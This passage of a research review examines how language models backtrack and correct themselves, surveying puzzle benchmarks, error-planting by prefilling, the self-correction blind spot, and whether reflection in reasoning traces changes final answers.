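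4. Row 4 lacks 2 and 4. Column 2 has a 2, so the second cell is 4 and the last is 2.

The finished rows are 4321, 2143, 1234 and 3412. A model that wrote only these steps would get the same exact-match score as QwQ without backtracking, so a correct grid doesn't prove that backtracking occurred. That model would arguably be the better solver, since QwQ had to backtrack only because it guessed when it could have deduced.

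The other 4×4 grid in the paper, which illustrates the scoring, also needs only forced moves. Two examples can't show how many of the 200 Sudokus need only forced moves. However, half of the 200 are 4×4, so a model could reach the top score of 50% without solving any 9×9 grids.

#### Choosing puzzles that need guesses

Experimenters can filter out puzzles that don't require guessing. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) does this for Snowflake Sudoku, a variant with irregular, snowflake-shaped grids. The researchers counted the guesses made by a simple program that fills in forced cells until it gets stuck, then guesses. Although none of the puzzles had superfluous clues, the program solved 96% of the smallest and 41% of some much larger ones without guessing. The researchers kept only puzzles for which the program needed at least one guess, and the median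 puzzle in their test set needs three.

This makes backtracking more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The count depends on which deduction rules the program uses, and a solver with more sophisticated rules would guess less often. A solver can also guess right the first time.

A network may not need to write out a search to solve these puzzles. Davis and colleagues trained a tiny network, specialised for them, to output the whole grid at once. It solved 99.3% of the filtered test puzzles up to a certain size. The network runs its input through the same layers 16 times, so it may do something like a search internally, but its output shows no backtracking.

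Language models seem to depend more on written reasoning. In another experiment, Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to answer Sudokus without a reasoning trace. It solved 98.6% of puzzles with one blank cell and 8.7% of those with 32 randomly chosen blanks. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard 9×9 puzzles with about 56 blanks, it solved none of 256 by the end of training, even with 32 tries at each. This suggests that such a model needs to write out intermediate steps, though those steps could be deductions rather than backtracking.

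### Vocabulary, length and different models

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that a model needs both knowledge and reflection to finish a crossword. The answer to one LR2Bench clue is the name of Seattle's WNBA team, and a model that doesn't know it can only try to work it out from crossing words. GPT-4o got 66.0% of crossword answers right and o1-mini 45.5%, but o1-mini solved almost twice as many Sudokus as GPT-4o. A single average over six puzzle types can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or reflection.

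Long reasoning can raise or lower a model's score. o1-preview wrote an average of 11,436 tokens per puzzle, compared with GPT-4o's 1,486, so it had far more room for deduction as well as reflection. But on drop quotes, QwQ-32B-Preview, which also reasons at length, placed 7.5% of the letters correctly, while Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer, placed 28.4%. QwQ filled in only a third of the letters.

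The same two models are also LR2Bench's closest comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. QwQ solved 31.5% of the Sudokus and Qwen2.5-32B solved 3.5%. But the models differ in training as well as in how much they write, and QwQ may simply have been trained on more problems like these.

It is better to vary the amount of reasoning within one model. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) does this with GPT-5.2. It has 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, such as drawing a loop through a grid or shading cells by numerical clues. In a single response, GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% with no reasoning, 9.3% at medium effort and 27.0% at the highest effort. Differences in vocabulary or training data can't explain this rise. But higher effort gives a model more of every kind of reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking and backtracking.

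Even here, some of the score depends on infrastructure. At the highest effort, 35% of requests failed after one to four hours without returning an answer. When GPT-5.2 did answer, it was right about 42% of the time, although the failed requests were probably for harder puzzles.

### Testing the check and the next move separately

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FINEREASON*, look inside the solving process instead of scoring only the final answer. They used a program to explore each puzzle as a tree. Each point in the tree is a state, meaning a partly solved puzzle, and each branch is one small move, such as adding a digit. They then gave models two tasks, with 500 states from each of four kinds of puzzle:

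- In state checking, the model decides whether a state can still lead to a solution. It may have to look several moves ahead, because a grid can break no rule yet and still be a dead end.
- In state transition, the model chooses the next move. From a solvable state it should move forward to a new state that isn't a known dead end. From a dead end it should undo the last move.

The table gives accuracy on checking, then on the next move. Guessing would score 50% on checking. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1 are reasoning models.

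| Puzzle | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (9×9) | 52.4% / 38.8% | 50.4% / 39.0% | 69.2% / 48.8% | 81.0% / 70.2% |
| Graph colouring | 56.4% / 49.4% | 56.8% / 45.8% | 92.6% / 46.4% | 94.6% / 65.0% |
| Game of 24 | 82.6% / 23.0% | 93.4% / 54.6% | 96.0% / 48.6% | 97.4% / 86.6% |
| Logic grid puzzles | 52.4% / 10.0% | 37.4% / 18.8% | 89.0% / 51.4% | 88.8% / 77.6% |

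o1 and GPT-4o both solved none of the complete Sudokus they tried, so their final answers did not show how differently they judged partial grids. o1 judged 81% of the partial grids correctly, while GPT-4o was close to chance. GPT-4o recognised only 6.4% of the dead ends because it called nearly every grid solvable. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking recognised 87.2% of the dead ends but also rejected about half of the solvable grids. o1 recognised 73.2% and rejected about 11% of the solvable grids.

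Scores on the two tasks don't fully explain which models solve puzzles, though. On the Game of 24, o1 did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash at both checking and choosing moves, but it solved only 54.1% of the complete puzzles, while Gemini solved 83.7%. Chen, Xu and colleagues take reversals like this as a sign that final-answer accuracy is unreliable. The reversals could equally mean that solving a puzzle takes some skill that neither task measures, such as keeping track of a long search.

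A human review of o1's checking errors suggests that many have little to do with backtracking. Misreading the given information accounted for 39.2% of the errors, the largest share, while problems with exploring alternatives and backtracking accounted for 17.6%. In one misreading, a clue said that Joey's cake was not the $125 one, but o1 still assigned it that price.

When choosing moves in Sudoku, most models did much better from solvable states than from dead ends. Their most common mistake was failing to return to the previous state. The only response marked correct at a dead end is to undo exactly one move, so a model that goes back two moves gets no credit, even if the state one move back is also a dead end.

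Neither task measures spontaneous reflection. In state checking, the model judges someone else's work, as in a critique benchmark. In the transition task, the prompt includes the correct verdict on whether the state is solvable, so that a checking error can't affect the result. This is a sensible way to separate the two skills, but it makes the verdict an oracle label, and a model that backtracks has already been told that it is at a dead end.

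Chen, Xu and colleagues also tested whether practice on the two tasks carries over to mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 2,000 examples. It scored 82.3% on GSM8K when all the examples were mathematics problems and 87.4% when half were puzzle tasks. On the harder MATH problems, the difference was only 0.7 points. In a smaller model, increasing the share of dead ends among the puzzle examples from 20% to 80% raised the GSM8K score from 74.8% to 77.4%, which hints that practice in recognising dead ends accounted for part of the benefit. However, the researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so the models may also have learned to finish sooner.

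#### Grading where a model goes back to

When a model backtracks, it can go back too far or not far enough, and its final answer doesn't show either error. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) makes each backtrack explicit. At every turn, the model adds a numbered step, finishes, or specifies an earlier step to return to. A program can then check whether the puzzle is still solvable from that step.

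One of their tasks is a maze-like network in which the model sees only the exits from its current position, so it can't use deduction to avoid unseen dead ends and has to explore and backtrack. A very small model's solve rate on these networks was 72.7 percentage points higher after training on both failed and successful paths than after training on successful paths alone. On 4×4 Sudoku, where deduction can replace much of the guessing, the gain was 17 to 18 points for a somewhat larger model.

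Puzzles that hide information force a model to backtrack, but something outside the model has to reveal the dead end, so the model is correcting itself in response to external feedback. Interactive puzzles such as ARC-AGI-3, in which a player works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, also provide feedback, so high scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* do not isolate intrinsic reflection in either sense.

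### Puzzle scores in 2026

LR2Bench itself is of little use for judging current models. In September 2025, its public leaderboard still listed only the models from the original paper. Other puzzles show how quickly scores have risen. In May 2025, Seely (2025) reported that the best models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Bench, a collection of unusual Sudoku variants, without help. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles each, and none of them solved any. In October, they tested newer models on 50 puzzles from each of three sets, again with no feedback:

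| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Hard Snowflake Sudoku | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

The Snowflake puzzles are those a simple program can't solve without guessing. The models solved nearly all of them, using 2,300 to 3,800 tokens per puzzle, so a lack of reflection is unlikely to explain failures on puzzles of this size.

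Many of the failures on Sudoku-Extreme were unfinished attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit of 100,000 tokens on 14 of the 50 puzzles and solved 27 of the other 36. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol failed 6 and 11 puzzles, respectively, because of technical errors. The completed wrong answers are better evidence of whether the models checked their work. GPT-6.1 Sol submitted 12 grids that broke a row, column or box rule, compared with 4 from GPT-6 Astra and 3 from Claude Opus 5.5. A final check of the grid should have exposed these mistakes, so either the model didn't check or it found the conflict and answered anyway.

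Scores on Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, are harder to interpret. Each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always with a row of 29 characters instead of 30. These are copying or counting errors, but a score based only on the final grid does not distinguish them from failed searches.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a well-known example of reading a lot into how accuracy and reasoning length change with puzzle complexity. It reports that reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond a certain complexity, and that they reasoned less as they approached that point. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on Galaxies, a puzzle about dividing a grid into symmetrical regions. The model used 21,186 tokens on average at the easy level and solved two of five puzzles. At the hard level it used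 5,402 and solved none. But on Solo, a version of Sudoku, GPT-5 solved all five normal puzzles and four of five hard ones, yet none of the five easy ones, on which it used only about 800 tokens. Difficulty can't explain that result, and with five puzzles per level, a formatting problem could look like a sudden loss of ability.

#### The same puzzles with a checker

To measure the effect of outside feedback, Waugh added a second condition in which models could make moves one at a time and call a program that reports any broken rule and its location. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort rose from 20.2% in a single response to 56.0% with the checker, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%. The ranking of the two models therefore reversed when they had feedback.

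The gain can't be attributed to the feedback alone, because the second condition also allowed many more attempts. The median run across all models took 29 turns. Each result comes from a single run, and the small sample makes the exact size of the gains uncertain.

### Whether the method survives rewording

If a model solves these puzzles by a general method of deducing, guessing and backtracking, rewording a puzzle without changing its logic shouldn't matter. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2-SAT, a simple form of Boolean satisfiability. Each clause offers two options, such as "Ann is on the red team or Bob is on the blue team". Ruling out one option forces the other, so ordinary programs solve even very long formulas quickly. The models tested had open weights and 14 to 120 billion parameters,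 so they were not the strongest of 2026.

Accuracy changed little across six fixed templates about subjects such as teams, doors and lights, but it fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the difficulty of extracting the clauses from the stories, and they add that models can recover the clauses when a prompt tells them to. The drop may therefore show only that models often don't translate a story into clauses unless asked, not that their solving method is fragile.

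Clause order also affected accuracy for every family of formula, even though it makes no logical difference. Shuffling helped in one family, perhaps because it broke up misleading groups of related clauses. Similarly, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) cites EHOP, a 2025 benchmark of hard optimisation problems, where performance depended heavily on how the problem was presented.

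The 2-SAT experiment also shows that a model can give the correct verdict without finding a valid solution. For one family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "satisfiable" every time, but only 8.3% of its proposed solutions satisfied all the clauses. A model that always answers "satisfiable" would get the same verdict score. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) guards against this by pairing each satisfiable formula with an unsatisfiable one. As the formulas grew, GPT-5 remained consistent across the pairs, while Claude Opus 4 almost stopped recognising unsatisfiable formulas.

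Es-sebbani and colleagues designed one family of formulas to make models revise their earlier choices. Making one group of variables true satisfies some of the clauses, and making a second group false satisfies others. A single "bridge" clause conflicts with that simple solution. If a model works through the clauses in order, a late bridge should force it to revise more than an early one. But the position of the bridge had no significant effect. The models often began by restating the clauses as an unordered set of constraints, so they could take the bridge into account before committing to any values.

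## Planting errors in the model's own reasoning

Models don't always make a mistake on a puzzle designed to cause one, so some experimenters plant an error in the model's reasoning and observe what it does next.

Planting also avoids some problems with natural errors. Different models make different mistakes, so a model that recovers more often may just have made mistakes that are easier to spot. And if a model writes 17 × 4 = 58 and carries on, nobody can tell whether it couldn't find the slip or didn't look. If it finds the same slip in someone else's working, it probably could have found it in its own.

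The usual way to plant an error is prefilling. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and it normally writes its whole turn. With prefilling, someone else writes the beginning of that turn and the model continues from there. Developers also use prefilling for ordinary purposes, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, recommends it for skipping introductions and getting output in a fixed format.

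An experimenter can ask "What is 1 + 1?", begin the model's turn with "The answer is 3." and let the model continue. Nothing in the text marks those words as someone else's. One of the main doubts about the method is that the model may still be able to detect that it didn't write them, because they may be unlike anything it would write.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; since revised) places the same error in either the user's turn or the model's. In one example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." The model replies that this is incorrect and the answer is 2. When the same sentence opens the model's own turn, the model stops there without correcting it.

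Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7% when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%. The blind spot is 0 if a model does equally well in both conditions, 100% if it never recovers from an error in its own turn, and negative if it does better with errors in its own turn.

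The benchmark has three datasets. The accuracy columns give averages over 14 open-weight models without a reasoning trace. The last column shows the effect of adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Questions | Planted error | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | A wrong answer to a trivial question, such as which letter follows A | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
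| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | A mistake that GPT-4.1 added to a worked school mathematics solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | A real mistake from a model's attempt at a harder problem | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 62.8% for four models on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, so it isn't limited to arithmetic. Tsui tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 separately, and their blind spots averaged 52.5% and 41.4%.

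Results varied widely around these averages. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn but only 24.0% of the errors in GSM8K-SC. Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched off, recovered from one of the 286 trivial errors.

#### Whether the model has to reply

Moving the error from the model's turn to the user's turn changes more than who seems to have made it. When "The answer is 3." is in the model's own turn, the model can stop there, because the sentence is a natural end to a response. When it is in the user's turn, the model has to write something, and it can solve the question from scratch without looking at the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who is speaking from whose turn comes next, and therefore describes the result as an effect of conversational role rather than authorship.

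In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a related comparison in which the model always gets a new turn. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, as a calculator's output, or in a block labelled as memory.

Repeating the claim under one of these labels made models much more likely to say explicitly that it was wrong. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, although each had only 30 problems. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, rejected the claim in 16.7% of mathematics problems when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, and in 70.0% when it was also repeated as memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning added 6.7 points, so the label mattered more than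 the repetition.

But the labels made no significant difference to final answers. Models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the wrong claim. All of these runs included a request to check, so they don't test spontaneous reflection. They do suggest that some of Tsui's gap in final answers comes from whether the model has to write a new reply.

### What adding "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2% over the three datasets, almost the same as the 90.8% its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored without it.

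Tsui uses the word "Wait" as a probe, and the result supports the conclusion that these models could recover from most of the planted errors but usually didn't start to on their own. The recovery is not evidence of spontaneous reflection, because the experimenter started the correction. "Wait" keeps the model from ending its response there, and in ordinary writing it often comes just before a change of mind. It works much like "check your answer", except that it appears in the model's own turn.

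The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers a model would spoil if "Wait" followed every response.

Chen, Su and colleagues argue that the role in which a wrong claim appears matters more than the word "Wait". On mathematics problems, repeating the claim in a user's message raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of explicit correction by 60.0 points. Putting "Wait" in front of the claim didn't help, as the rate then rose by 56.7 points. This doesn't contradict Tsui's result, because a user who writes "Wait" is doing something different from a model that continues after writing it.

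A trigger for self-correction also can't supply an ability the model lacks. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting statements of uncertainty steered four open-weight models away from wrong paths, and that the main obstacle to self-correction was the models' failure to monitor their own reasoning as they wrote. Even when the models had the location of the error, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

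### Where the gap comes from

Tsui's explanation is that models rarely see corrections during the training that turns them into assistants. In several common datasets for this training, the median example contains no correction markers (words such as "But"), while the medians in two datasets of reasoning traces are 30 and 170. The comparison is rough because reasoning traces are much longer and the markers don't always introduce a correction.

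A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces containing corrections, over 98% of them from non-mathematical sources, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%:

| Dataset | Accuracy, error in model's turn | Accuracy, error in user's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
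| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The model became much better at recovering from errors in its own turn. But on two datasets it also became worse at handling errors in the user's turn, so the reduction in the blind spot overstates the improvement there. On SCLI5, the blind spot fell to 8.8%, but it would have fallen only to 22.3% if accuracy on user-turn errors had stayed the same.

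#### Changing the activations

Tsui also tried to change the model's behaviour without changing any text or retraining the model. For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded these at the end of each planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two recordings gives a direction that roughly separates "the model said this" from "the user said this". Tsui then used a technique called steering to push the model's activations towards the user side while it processed an error in its own turn.

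At moderate strength, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while steering equally strongly in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. The same direction also worked on the other two datasets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where it had little blind spot to begin with. So the model's internal representation of the role affects whether it recovers, although steering at this strength closed well under half of the gap on GSM8K-SC.

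At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before it corrected the error, as if the earlier text had become a user's message. This fits both Tsui's account and the simpler idea that the model recovers when it begins a new reply. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

#### A proposed mathematical explanation

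In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a more general theory. A small disturbance to a model's internal state at one token affects its state at the next. They describe each step by a matrix and multiply the matrices to describe a whole passage. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If the same product acted repeatedly, disturbances would die out when ρ is below 1 and could grow when it is above 1.

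They say that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also say that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when κ, the relative size of the disturbance it causes, satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

These two claims don't fit together. When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word that causes a disturbance passes the test. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in these cases, yet these are the only cases in which their theory predicts a blind spot. They reproduce Tsui's "Wait" result using ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. In their proof, they also derive the opposite inequality, that κ must be below the threshold, before asserting that it must be above.

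The theory doesn't match Tsui's experiment, either. It treats an error in the user's turn as fixed text and an error in the model's turn as an internal disturbance, but Tsui typed both errors in as text. Petrova and Vejsiu's reported results are also inconsistent. They give 64.5% as the blind spot across four language models, but their separate figures are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The paper proposes a quantity that others could measure, but it does not establish why the blind spot occurs.

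### Recovery before chat training

If a few thousand examples or a single word can bring out self-correction, the ability probably comes from earlier training. Researchers at Essential AI looked for it in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model only learns to continue text. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), they tested 40 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

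The researchers distinguish two kinds of reflection by the source of the error. In situational reflection, a model deals with faulty reasoning from elsewhere, in this case mostly correct solutions into which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 had inserted errors. In self-reflection, it deals with its own failed attempts, so the errors were not planted. In both cases, the researchers added "Wait," after the faulty reasoning and let the model continue.

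They also classify reflection by what the model writes. Reflection is explicit if the model identifies and addresses the mistake in its text, whether or not its final answer is right. It is implicit if the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake. By these definitions, every right answer counts as reflection, even if the model ignored the faulty reasoning or guessed.

Six datasets and 40 checkpoints gave 240 combinations. The checkpoint showed situational reflection at least once in 231 of them, and self-reflection at least once in 154. One success was enough to count, which was easier to achieve on larger datasets such as the situational version of GSM8K, with 9,070 items. The self-reflection datasets had between 41 and 988 items, and they included only questions that every checkpoint of the same model size had got wrong. Self-reflection may therefore have been less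 common partly because the questions were fewer and harder. The paper also says that models showed some ability to self-correct in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but this figure is 154 out of 240 combinations, and the success rate per attempt was much lower.

Models with more pre-training tended to recover better from other sources' errors, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used. For the models' own errors, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 depending on the dataset. The models increasingly said they had made a mistake, but their ability to correct it improved less consistently.

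#### Separating the effect of the trigger

To see how much "Wait," contributed, the researchers compared it with no trigger and with "Wait, I made a mistake" on one of the mathematics datasets. Even with no trigger, models sometimes reached the right answer, and did so more often with more pre-training. They did much better when the text said outright that there was a mistake. Accuracy with "Wait," fell between the two and closely followed this formula:

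accuracy with "Wait," = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Here e is how often the model reflects explicitly after "Wait,", a is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and b is its accuracy through implicit reflection with no trigger. As an invented example, if e is 40%, a is 50% and b is 10%, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. "Wait," seems to help mainly by making the model more likely to say that something is wrong. Once it does, it performs about as well as it does after "Wait, I made a mistake".

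### How well planted errors represent natural ones

Planted errors are useful only if models respond to them as they would to their own. Tsui checked this by collecting errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, then showing each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 9.9% of cases on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with marked errors, compared with 65.2% for the planted errors in GSM8K-SC. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised its ProcessBench rate only to 12.4%.

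The blind-spot formula doesn't work for these errors because Tsui chose only ones the model had failed to correct, so the model's own-turn accuracy is always zero. Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as the minimum share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. In the remaining cases, the models may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Even the minimum may be slightly too high, since a new turn gives the model another attempt, which could succeed by luck.

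Tsui replies to the objection that planted errors are needed to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it, and that the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail in real use. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the blind spot may explain only a small part of why models leave their own mistakes uncorrected.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models recognised planted and natural errors at very different rates, even when the errors looked alike. They trained three small models on multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku solutions with planted errors. After each error, the training text included "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural ones made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

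Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted Sudoku errors but 8% of natural ones, and Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors but 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of cases, its output acknowledged a mistake and then repeated it.

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors per model and generated 10,000 planted candidates for each. At least 95% of the natural errors appeared exactly among the candidates, so the planted errors weren't simply the wrong type. Wu and colleagues suggest that natural errors depend on context: a model makes a particular mistake where the context makes that mistake look correct. A random planted error usually falls in a different context, where it is easier to spot. These were very small models trained on a narrow task, so the gap between detecting planted and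 natural errors may be smaller in other models. Still, a high score on planted errors doesn't guarantee a high score on natural ones.

#### Whether the model can tell that the text isn't its own

A model may also respond differently to planted text because it can tell that the text isn't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They found questions on which a model always made the same choice, then prefilled its turn with an argument for the other option.

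When asked afterwards whether someone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the prefills, depending on where the text was, and never wrongly claimed that its own text had been inserted. When the inserted text was written as reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time, often without flagging the text as foreign. In a separate test, models asked only to continue a conversation with a replaced turn almost never mentioned the replacement.

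*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. It also reports that models recognise their own text after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. The prompt for its detection test includes a 50% chance of prefilling and a list of signs to look for, so the test doesn't show how often a model would notice without being told.

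If a model recognises that a planted error isn't its own, this could bias Self-Correction Bench in either direction. The model might treat the error like a user's mistake and correct it more readily, which would make the blind spot look too small. It might also go along with the inserted text, since developers use prefilling to direct a model's response, and that would make the blind spot look too large. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the planted errors in each model's own style.

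### Reasoning models

Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots in Tsui's test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, did slightly better with errors in its own turn than in the user's on both of the harder datasets. But the 8-billion-parameter version recovered from only 46.2% of the trivial errors in its own turn, compared with 90.6% in the user's, so training on reasoning traces doesn't always remove the blind spot.

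von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models more extensively. They took each model's own correct reasoning, cut it at one of five points, and disrupted it in one of seven ways. Some disruptions were misleading, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, while others were just noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five of the answers were right.

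The models nearly always recovered, though larger ones did better and early disruptions did more harm than late ones. (*Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a similar study of 13 models, cites earlier work that found errors near the end to be the most harmful.) Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help recovery. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, these expressions became less common and accuracy fell. Some disruptions also made the reasoning more than three times as long.

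This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. It used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so a model could often recover by solving the problem again. Also, one of the published examples of a "wrong" step is correct. In that problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a new number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step restates this and adds that the new number is 500 plus the original, which is also true (the original is 64, and 564 = 9 × 64 − 12). If many of the planted steps are like this, the models had fewer errors to recover from than the results imply.

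A right final answer doesn't show that the model corrected the error in its trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that R1 models explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of planted errors in school mathematics problems, even though they often reached the right answer. Qwen3-4B, another reasoning model, explicitly corrected 42.7% of errors in those problems and 81.9% in a harder set. When Chen, Su and colleagues asked for an audit, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the planted claim in all 57 trials, but it was responding to a request.

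Outside researchers can't run these tests on many of the strongest models. Anthropic's guidance says that prefilling doesn't work with Claude's extended thinking. Agno's release notes, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), say that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling, and Anthropic's developer reference, *Messages*, also mentions models that disallow it. An experimenter can still put a faulty answer in an earlier model turn and add a new user message, but the model then replies to that message, so the test no longer shows whether it would have corrected the error within the same response.

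## Whether reflection in the trace changes the answer

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me double-check" unprompted. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model made this behaviour famous as the "aha moment". DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and reported that habits such as verifying steps, reflecting and trying other methods emerged from this training. Liu, Chen and colleagues replied in a blog post the same year that much of this reflection is superficial and doesn't improve results.

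The dispute is about both where reflection comes from and whether it helps. Researchers at Essential AI found some reflection in models that had only been pre-trained, so reinforcement learning probably strengthens an existing tendency. To tell whether reflection helps, one has to check what happened to the answer, because a trace full of "wait" isn't enough to show this.

### Text after the first answer

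In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models do after writing an answer but before they stop reasoning. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, the largest being DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 685 billion parameters. The responses covered five sets of mathematics problems, from the fairly easy MATH-500 to the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

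Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and recorded every line containing a candidate answer, meaning a value that answers the question or would do so after one trivial step. Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. A program then marked both candidates, which gives five possible outcomes:

- right, then right again
- wrong, then the same wrong answer
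- wrong, then a different wrong answer
- wrong, then right
- right, then wrong

The first two outcomes, both confirmatory, made up over 90% of reflections. For most models, under 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The paper reports that text after the first candidate answer used 16.8–47.8% of all tokens, although its detailed breakdown works out to 15–41%. That text raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

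The table shows four of the models, averaged over the five problem sets. The last column is the gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is a minimum for the recovery rate, because any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones would have reduced the gain.

| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Tokens after first candidate | Wrong first answers repaired, at least |
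|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% | 19% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% | 14% |

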